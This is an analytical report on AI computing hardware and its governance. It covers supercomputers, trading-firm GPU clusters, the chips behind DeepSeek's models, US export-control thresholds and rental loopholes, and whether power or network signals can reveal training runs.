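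Several countries have built similar machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol uses the same chip as JUPITER and opened in 2025. The US Department of Energy opened El Capitan the same year at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The double-precision speeds in the table were measured in benchmark runs, and the 16-bit speeds are the chips' combined peak speeds.

| Machine | Accelerators | Double precision, FLOP/s | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | Power |
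|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 24 × 10¹⁸ | 11 MW |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 0.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | about 5 MW |
| El Capitan, United States | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 44 × 10¹⁸ | about 30 MW |

El Capitan is hard for an observer to classify. It belongs to a state and does military work, and its chips could train a large language model, yet nuclear simulation accounts for all of them. The Department of Energy's later plans are more openly aimed at AI. In October 2025, the department announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, about as many chips as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra.

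Advertised speeds for these machines are not always comparable. insideHPC gives JUPITER more than 40 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for AI, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Grace Hopper GH200 Powers 1 ExaFLOPS Jupiter Supercomputer* gives 90 × 10¹⁸. The chips' combined peak for ordinary 8-bit calculations is about 48 × 10¹⁸. The higher figure probably reflects a doubled peak that Nvidia also quotes, which applies to matrices in which half the numbers are zero. Developers seldom use such matrices in training.

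An observer could also underestimate JUPITER's chip count from its reported power. HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* gives a figure of 11 megawatts. By Epoch AI's rule for H100 servers, 24,000 chips at full load would need about 29 megawatts of IT power, so 11 is probably an average or the draw under lighter work. Someone who knew only the 11-megawatt figure would estimate from the same rule that the site held about 9,000 accelerators.

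Operators of public research machines usually say what they own. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which has counts up to October 2026, treats its numbers for national supercomputers as exact because the operators publish them. Its numbers for large companies are announced commitments or best available estimates.

#### When double precision is a clue

Some AI chips are bad at scientific simulation because they are slow at double-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800 has reduced double-precision performance and slower links between the GPUs in a server, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It was still a very good chip for language models. Nvidia has since also cut double-precision performance on some of its unrestricted chips. A B300 does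 little more than 10¹² double-precision FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of a B200's speed, because Nvidia used the space for low-precision circuits.

An inspector who found thousands of B300s at a supposed centre for nuclear or climate simulation would have good reason to doubt the description. GH200s suit both simulation and AI, so finding them would not show what the centre was for. Even the B300s would not be conclusive, because programmers can imitate double precision by combining many low-precision multiplications, although this is slower. The inspector would also have to see the chips or the invoices to identify the model.

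### What trading firms compute

Trading firms have at least three uses for computers, and only one of them closely resembles AI training.

High-speed trading depends on reacting to a price change before competitors do. Light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond, so firms rent space for their servers inside or next to the exchange's building. The fastest systems use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the firm can rearrange to make one simple decision with almost no delay. Such a system is small and far too slow at arithmetic to train a large model.

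Risk simulation estimates how much a firm could lose. The software generates thousands of possible futures for interest rates, share prices and currencies, then recalculates the value of every contract in each one. If a bank has 100,000 futures and 1,000 servers, each server can work through 100 of them independently and send back the results. This takes a lot of arithmetic, often in double precision and sometimes on GPUs, but the servers exchange little data, so they can use a cheap network, unlike a frontier training cluster.

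The third use is training models to predict prices. A network reads a long sequence of past orders and trades, predicts where the price will go next, and learns from its errors in the same way as a language model. A firm can use a larger model if it plans to hold a share for hours than if it must decide within microseconds. Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at the trading firm Jane Street, discussed this trade-off between delay and computing power in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which the blogger songkwwwwwww summarised in *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*.

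#### XTX Markets

The London trading firm XTX Markets, which has only 300 employees, says it has over 25,000 GPUs in its research cluster and forecasts the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments.

XTX does not specify the types of its GPUs, so their number is only a rough guide to computing power. An undated article, eFinancialCareers' *The most powerful AI jobs in finance are at XTX Markets*, put an earlier fleet at 20,000 GPUs, of which an estimated 10,000 were A100s and the rest were V100s, an older chip. Their combined peak 16-bit performance would match that of only about 4,400 H100s. The present fleet could be several times as powerful if the chips added since then are recent ones, but outsiders cannot tell from the total number of GPUs.

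XTX also has more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage. The text for a language model with 15 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, so XTX could store it more than 10,000 times over. Market records are enormous. This much storage would be unusual at a site that trained only on text, but not at one that trained on video. JUPITER also has nearly an exabyte.

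A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, reports that XTX has been running its research on a supercomputer in Iceland and building its own data centre in Kajaani, Finland, on land with room for four more. XTX chose Kajaani for its cheap electricity, tax incentives and cold air, which an AI developer would also look for.

#### Jane Street and Hudson River Trading

Jane Street does not publish a total for the whole firm, but it has shown visitors one hall. Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks at a site in Texas, which the firm refitted for liquid cooling. That is 72 GPUs per rack, as in the Nvidia racks at many frontier AI sites. Patel, who toured the hall, noticed that the racks used all the site's electricity but filled only a small part of the floor. At a little over 100 kilowatts a rack, they would draw about 6 megawatts.

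If these are GB200s, each has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation for 90 days, the hall could do:

4,032 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One room at a trading firm could therefore match the training compute of GPT-4. It would need almost a decade to match GPT-6 Astra.

Jane Street is also renting on a much larger scale. According to Verdict, it agreed to spend roughly $6 billion with CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, and will receive systems from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation at several sites. Another trading firm, Hudson River Trading, will train its models on Vera Rubin racks and B200s, according to CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform*. CoreWeave also rents computers to OpenAI, and a new contract could switch a building from predicting share prices to training chatbots, much as Colossus 1 changed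 customers.

### High-Flyer builds Fire-Flyer 2

Liang Wenfeng and his colleagues founded High-Flyer, a Chinese fund that trades using computer models, in 2015. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan (almost $14 billion). Liang told the journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that the firm had started with a single graphics card and owned 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. According to *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, a Reuters report by Baptista, the firm's first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 GPUs, cost 200 million yuan and began operating in 2020. The second, Fire-Flyer 2, followed a year later with about 10,000 A100 GPUs and cost 1 billion yuan.

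High-Flyer could buy the A100s freely, since the United States did not restrict their sale to China until September 2022.

WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* says that High-Flyer built the clusters to analyse financial data, but Liang told Yu that for trading alone "just a few cards would be enough". He attributed the chip purchase to curiosity about what AI could do, and said that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 had made the need for computing power obvious. He said this in May 2023, when ChatGPT was famous and he was recruiting for a new AI company, so he had some reason to make the purchase sound far-sighted. He probably also understated how much computing power a large trading firm can use, given what XTX and Jane Street have bought since.

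The cluster's design gives a better idea of what its builders expected. An and colleagues, who worked on it, say they planned it for deep learning in general. Most popular models in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters, so a whole model could fit on one GPU and little data had to pass between GPUs. The builders therefore chose A100s on PCIe cards, which plug into ordinary servers but lack the fast links of Nvidia's own DGX machines. Each server had eight GPUs sharing one network card, whereas a DGX had nine cards.

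They also divided the servers into two zones of about 600, with few cables between them, and limited the scheduling software to running one job across both zones at a time. This layout needed 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for a standard DGX cluster of the same size. Each GPU multiplied matrices about 83% as fast as a DGX GPU, but each server cost 60% as much as a DGX server and used 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. The whole cluster drew just over 3 megawatts.

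The builders left room in each server for NVLink bridges, small connectors that join two neighbouring GPUs at 600 gigabytes a second, but did not buy them at first because they cost extra and can fail. They added the bridges later for language models. This modest upgrade left the GPUs, the building and most of the network unchanged.

High-Flyer's scheduling software also made the change of purpose easier. It can interrupt any job, save its parameters and reassign the servers to another user, so the operators could move GPUs from trading research to language models without changing the hardware.

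The cheap network slowed training somewhat. When the engineers trained a 16-billion-parameter language model on 640 GPUs instead of 40, it ran about 12 times as fast rather than the ideal 16. At an optimistic 30% utilisation, all 10,000 chips together could have done about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a third of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek's models

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new organisation DeepSeek. The company's papers support only a weaker version of the common claim that the trading cluster then trained the models that made DeepSeek famous.

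An and colleagues say that Fire-Flyer 2 "supports the training tasks" of DeepSeek's language models, and cite six papers on models from the first DeepSeek LLM to DeepSeek-V2 and later specialised ones. This wording could cover preliminary experiments as well as final training runs. For V2, it probably refers at least partly to preliminary experiments, because Baptista reports that DeepSeek claimed to have trained V2 and V3 on H800s and H20s.

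*DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), which introduces a family of models for writing software, mentions two clusters, one of A100s and one of H800s. The A100 cluster is very likely Fire-Flyer 2, since both use NVLink bridges to join GPUs in pairs. The paper does not say which models were trained on which cluster.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 GPUs, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its H800 servers were much better suited to language models than High-Flyer's Fire-Flyer 2 servers. Each had eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, which gave it 16 times the network capacity, although its GPUs were only about three times as fast. The engineers still had to work around the slow links between H800s within a server, and they avoided splitting individual layers across GPUs during training.

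*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that engineers first ran trials for R1, the reasoning model that caused a sell-off in technology shares in January 2025, on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. They then trained a first version, R1-Zero, for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 itself for another 80 hours on the same chips. The A100s may well have belonged to Fire-Flyer 2. If so, the old trading cluster was still useful for testing ideas more than three years after it opened, although the main training ran on newer chips.

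#### DeepSeek-V4

The hardware used to train DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is in dispute. Two months earlier, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, The Straits Times). The official did not say how the government knew. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* later cited two unnamed people in the chip industry who said DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips, though it could run on Huawei's.

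Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published model files. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, in an order that depends on how many processing units the GPU has. Training leaves a few of these numbers unchanged, for example in rows for tokens that never appeared in the data. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue selected 469 such rows in V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of them exactly, while an H100 reproduced none.

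The method identifies only the chips that produced the starting numbers. Engineers could have moved the model to other hardware afterwards, so the finding does not establish the claim in Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* that DeepSeek trained the models on Blackwells. Specially configured AMD chips also remain a possible match for the larger V4-Pro. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that DeepSeek could have rented the chips abroad and that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. DeepSeek seems likely to have had access to Blackwells, but their number, owner and location are still unknown.

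### Could anyone have foreseen DeepSeek from High-Flyer's purchase?

High-Flyer was one of the largest GPU owners in China. Yu cites a Chinese business magazine's finding that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023. Most of the others were big technology companies that were building language models. Owning 10,000 GPUs in China was therefore quite a good sign at the time that a company could start building language models.

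It was a less reliable sign of who would succeed, and with how much computing power. Yu also repeats a common belief of the time, that training a large model from scratch took at least 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 chips with the combined peak performance of about 6,500 A100s.

The chips also didn't show what High-Flyer wanted them for. One of Liang's business partners told the Financial Times, as relayed by Fortune (2025), that Liang had talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models and that "we didn't take him seriously". The partner knew Liang and had heard his plan, but still misjudged it. An outsider who saw only the invoice would have known less, and trading would have been a sufficient explanation for the purchase.

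If XTX bought about 10,000 A100s, as estimated, it made almost the same purchase as High-Flyer, but it is still a trading firm. Jane Street and Hudson River Trading have newer chips and are also still trading firms. An analyst who treated every trading firm with a large cluster as a future AI developer would have been right about High-Flyer and wrong about the other three.

The better warnings came from High-Flyer's public statements and actions. In 2022 its researchers told an Nvidia conference how they made Fire-Flyer 2 train AI models more efficiently. Liang began hiring for the language-model team at the end of that year, and the company announced its plans on WeChat in April 2023, about 20 months before it released V3. A government that wanted to hide such a programme would use the same chips without announcing it.

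## Why do export rules define chips by performance, not purpose?

In October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions on AI chips to all buyers in China, which meant it had to define how a dangerous computer differs from an ordinary one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods, wrote the criteria. BIS could not watch what buyers computed, so it based most of the criteria on speed. It has revised them repeatedly since, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just short of them, and has added tests of purpose where speed alone gave awkward results.

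### A supercomputer in 41,600 cubic feet

The October 2022 rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in double precision (64 bits), or 200 × 10¹⁵ in single precision (32 bits), within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Racks 6.5 feet tall covering 6,400 square feet of floor would fill that volume. The volume limit restricts the definition to machines packed closely enough to work well on one problem.

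Whether a machine counts as a supercomputer under the definition doesn't depend on whether it simulates warheads or predicts share prices. El Capitan, the American nuclear-weapons computer, reaches 18 times the double-precision limit, while the CPU section planned for JUPITER reaches only a twentieth of it. The trading firm Jane Street's hall in Texas would also count as a supercomputer if its 4,032 GPUs are GB200s. At about 40 × 10¹² double-precision FLOP/s each, they would together reach about 160 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is above the limit.

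The definition also suits scientific computing better than AI. Nvidia's B300 is so slow at double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic that an operator would need roughly 80,000 of them to reach the 64-bit limit. The definition still covers clusters of such chips only because fewer than 3,000 would reach the 32-bit limit.

The definition of a supercomputer matters because exporters need a licence for chips they know are going into one in China, even if the chips would otherwise be too slow to need one. The fastest chips are on a separate list and need a licence wherever in China they are going.

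### Total processing performance

BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, so the first two terms together equal the trillions of operations per second on a data sheet. The bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but gets the same TPP from both:

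1,979 × 8 ≈ 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure is for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero, and is double the peak for dense ones. The rules count only the dense peak, so an exporter has to halve the listed figure. The H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, has a dense 8-bit peak of 296 trillion operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a peak of 660.6 trillion and a TPP of about 5,285.

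The most important threshold is 4,800.

| Chip | TPP | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 1.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is above the threshold and the H20 is far below it. Yet the H20 is much better at running large language models because it has more memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. It also has fast links to other GPUs, which the RTX 4090 lacks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the H20 outperforms even the H100 by 20% at inference, which is consistent with the ratio of their memory bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35.

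TPP also overstates how fast the RTX 4090 is in normal training. The card reaches its peak speed only when it adds up results in 16 bits. With the more accurate 32-bit sums that training software normally uses, it runs at half that speed, which would lower its score to about 2,640. The rules use the highest theoretical speed because an exporter can look it up and a manufacturer can't easily dispute it.

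### From the A800 to the H20

Under the October 2022 version of the rules, a chip that met the performance threshold needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Nvidia cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its computing performance the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800, which was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to IFP.

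BIS dropped the link-speed condition in a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that the agency said it was closing loopholes. The A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their arithmetic speed alone.

The revision also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones. A data-centre chip now belongs to the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second class covers chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

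The H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic switched off. Its density is therefore:

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

Nvidia's H20 chip falls short of the second class of controlled chips by 32 points of total processing performance (TPP) on one test and by 0.3 of performance density on the other. Nvidia almost certainly chose the chip's speed to stay below the thresholds.

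#### "Not designed or marketed" for data centres

The density tests would have caught many ordinary graphics cards, so BIS exempted chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The exemption depends on the manufacturer's purpose, which an official can judge from the product's design and advertising. A buyer can still put such cards in a data centre.

Even a gaming card needed a licence for China, or at least advance notice to BIS, if its TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which has 14,592 processing cores instead of the RTX 4090's 16,384 and a TPP of about 4,700. But gaming cards keep getting faster, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has a TPP of about 6,700.

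The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trusts such descriptions less when a factory makes chips to another company's design. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for these factories, which must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS has since narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer is based.

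### What the seller has to know

An exporter that ships a listed chip without a required licence breaks the law even if it did not know the chip was listed. End-use and end-user rules, by contrast, apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or buyer. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that this includes awareness that such a use or buyer is highly probable. In July 2025 one exporter agreed to pay $140 million in a settlement that relied on this broader meaning.

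These rules can apply to chips below every threshold, as Nvidia found with the H20. By spring 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of them. IFP calculated that a site could hold about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer, so the companies would have needed almost 500 separate sites to stay within the law. They were very unlikely to spread the chips out this way, because AI developers gain so much from putting them together. The government then told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, because of the risk that buyers would use it in supercomputers. IFP did not need to know what the chips would compute, but because it reasoned from the order as a whole, it could not identify which sites would break the rules.

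For most sales, the exporter depends on what the buyer discloses. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises operators to get written promises that customers will not develop advanced AI models or military AI, and to reserve the right to audit them. Morgan Lewis warns that a signed statement can't by itself outweigh warning signs. In May 2025 guidance, BIS listed some of these signs, such as a customer that will not disclose where its parent company is based, or a data centre without enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. It also recommended extra scrutiny of sites of 10 megawatts or more.

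Official reviews have similar limits. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company the Commerce Department had cleared to receive H200s. Reporters found an empty building at its listed address, and the property managers had no record of the company. This one visit raised doubts that reviewers had either missed or set aside, though it doesn't show where any chips went. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

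### Renting the chips instead

Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for an entity headquartered in China. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing time, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

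An end-use promise is much less useful when the buyer rents out the chips. A data-centre operator in Malaysia can truthfully describe its business as commercial cloud computing when it buys them, then take on a Chinese AI developer as a customer a year later. The chips stay in the same racks, and the exporter has no part in the new contract.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, tries to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The limit counts all the chips those companies can use, including those in other data centres that share the work:

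12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% utilisation for 90 days, 758 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of the estimate for training GPT-4. By Epoch AI's rule, they would draw a little over 0.9 megawatts of IT power, less than a tenth of the level at which BIS had earlier advised extra scrutiny. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP per chip as the H100. Their total of 32 million TPP would exceed the limit. The 512 H800s used to train R1 total 8.1 million TPP and would be under it, although R1 started from the finished V3.

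Under the new rule, a later change of customers counts as a transfer that may need its own licence. The seller must also obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough evidence, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centres therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but the evidence still comes from them and their customers. The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States because nobody has exported them, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting GPUs in Texas.

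#### An exemption for recommendation models

BIS exempted computing for commercial recommender systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exporter must report each arrangement to BIS.

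Here the law depends on the workload, which can't be identified from hardware like that of Meta's GEM cluster. A Chinese social media company could rent a large cluster for its video feed under the exemption and load a language model on it later. That would break the rule, but the report to BIS would stay the same until someone corrected it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the details of the exemption among the questions BIS has left open.

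The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud computing but that Congress has not passed. Despite its earlier advice, BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre that sold more than half its computing to one Chinese company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the new rule as an important step (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

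### The rules in December 2026

| Control | What triggers a licence requirement |
|---|---|
| Chip list | TPP of 4,800, or lower scores with high density, for about 45 countries |
| Supercomputer rule | Knowledge that chips are going into a supercomputer in China or another embargoed country |
| Headquarters rule | Advanced chips for a company based in China or another embargoed country, wherever it operates |
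| Data-centre rule | Knowledge that a foreign site provides more than 12 million TPP to such companies |

The 45 countries include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November because it considered smuggling or diversion to China more likely there. American companies in those five do not need a licence if their suppliers file monthly reports. The new rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced.

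#### H20 and H200 sales to China

A high TPP triggers a licence requirement, but the government can still approve the sale. In summer 2025 it reversed its position and agreed to license the H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the threshold. In January 2026 BIS began considering such applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies. IFP had proposed a memory bandwidth criterion in 2025, because the H20 had shown that TPP leaves out much of what makes a chip useful.

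Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions. Exports to China may not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and a third party in the United States must test the chips.

Few H200s reached China at first, and Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also had reason to delay imports, since it wanted companies to buy domestic processors. It let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company's American licence probably covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

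In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping any licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H20 and H200, to China. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. Both chips remain legal to sell there under licence.

Financial Express also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Kessler had also described earlier exports as minimal. Many of the chips may have come through other sellers, or the count may be wrong.

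### The case for a number, and its costs

High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s in 2021 is a good argument for ignoring purpose. If American rules had then depended only on the chips' purpose, the fund could have truthfully said that it traded shares. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) would have applied whatever the fund's founder hoped to do with the cluster. Such a limit is also easy to apply, since an exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet.

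The rules also burden buyers whom nobody suspects. Suppose a Brazilian weather service wants 32 H100s to train a forecasting model like GraphCast. The chips now need a licence whatever their use, and the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders is gone along with the rest of that rule. Yet 32 H100s could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Unlike the 12 million TPP limit, the chip list applies regardless of quantity.

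A fixed number also goes out of date. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). According to IFP, news of the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. The controls also applied only to memory sold separately, not to memory already attached to an H20.

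TPP can also be misleading for new chips. The B300 has a TPP of 54,000 and the B200 has 36,000, although their peak speeds at 8 and 16 bits are much the same. The B300 scores higher because it is faster with 4-bit numbers, and the rules use whichever precision gives the highest score. A regulator using TPP to compare a B300 cluster with a B200 cluster would therefore overrate the B300s for most training.

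These faults are reasons to revise the performance rules often and include an allowance for small orders. They are weaker reasons to define chips by declared purpose instead, because regulators can use public data to correct a wrong performance score but often can't correct a false declaration that way.

### A European limit for models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a compute threshold to the model instead of the hardware. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

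At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and 758 would take a little over a year. Neither data centre's owner would have any duty under the presumption if it trained only small models. GEM may well exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days, but the European test applies the computation threshold only to general-purpose models, and a model that only ranks advertisements is not one.

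The United States briefly had a similar rule. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations if their developers kept the parameters private. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly ten times as many operations, but BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

A developer can calculate its own training compute quite accurately from its records. But a regulator that suspected an undeclared model would first have to find out which of the data centre's computations were used to train it.

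## Can a computation be identified from power, network or chip readings?

The main physical evidence of how a site's accelerators are used is the electricity they draw, the data they exchange and the chips' own records of their activity. In laboratory tests, researchers can usually tell training from inference using instruments attached to a chip, but nobody seems to have shown that they can tell a language model from an advertising model this way. Most of the signals are also weak or absent outside the building.

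### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work in step. After each batch, they must all exchange the adjustments they calculated, called gradients, before any can start on the next. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that this makes a site's power draw rise and fall. The accelerators draw close to their maximum power while they calculate and can drop close to idle while they exchange gradients. Saving a copy of the parameters to storage causes a similar but less frequent drop.

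*EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, puts the drop for an H100 at 80%, within milliseconds. For a chip drawing 700 watts, that is 560 watts. The roughly 16,000 H100s that trained the largest Llama 3.1 model could therefore have swung together by:

16,000 × 560 watts ≈ 9 megawatts

If the roughly 100,000 GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra each drew a kilowatt, and their power use fell by 80 percent while they exchanged data, the swing would be 80 megawatts. Both the percentage and the swing are upper estimates, because engineers try to keep the chips calculating during the exchange. The 80-megawatt estimate is still in line with Choukse and colleagues, who expect swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts from the largest jobs.

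Choukse and colleagues recorded the power drawn by one large job on racks of H100 servers. Most of the fluctuation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster ripples, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, during the busy part of each slower cycle.

Network traffic follows the same pattern, because each exchange of gradients produces a burst of data. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training a language model with 8 billion parameters sent about 2 gigabytes a second, averaged over five minutes. Inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second.

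They also estimated the gap for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a group of chips that holds one copy of the model has to send that much and receive as much again in each step:

2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, they assumed a group of 72 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

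72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much traffic between groups. The step time and token rate are rough guesses, but the gap would still be very large even if each were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Why inference looks steadier

When chips answer users' requests, each group handles its own requests and doesn't need to wait for the others. The total load follows demand, so it tends to rise when people are awake and fall when they are asleep. Over a few seconds, changes in the separate groups' loads mostly cancel out.

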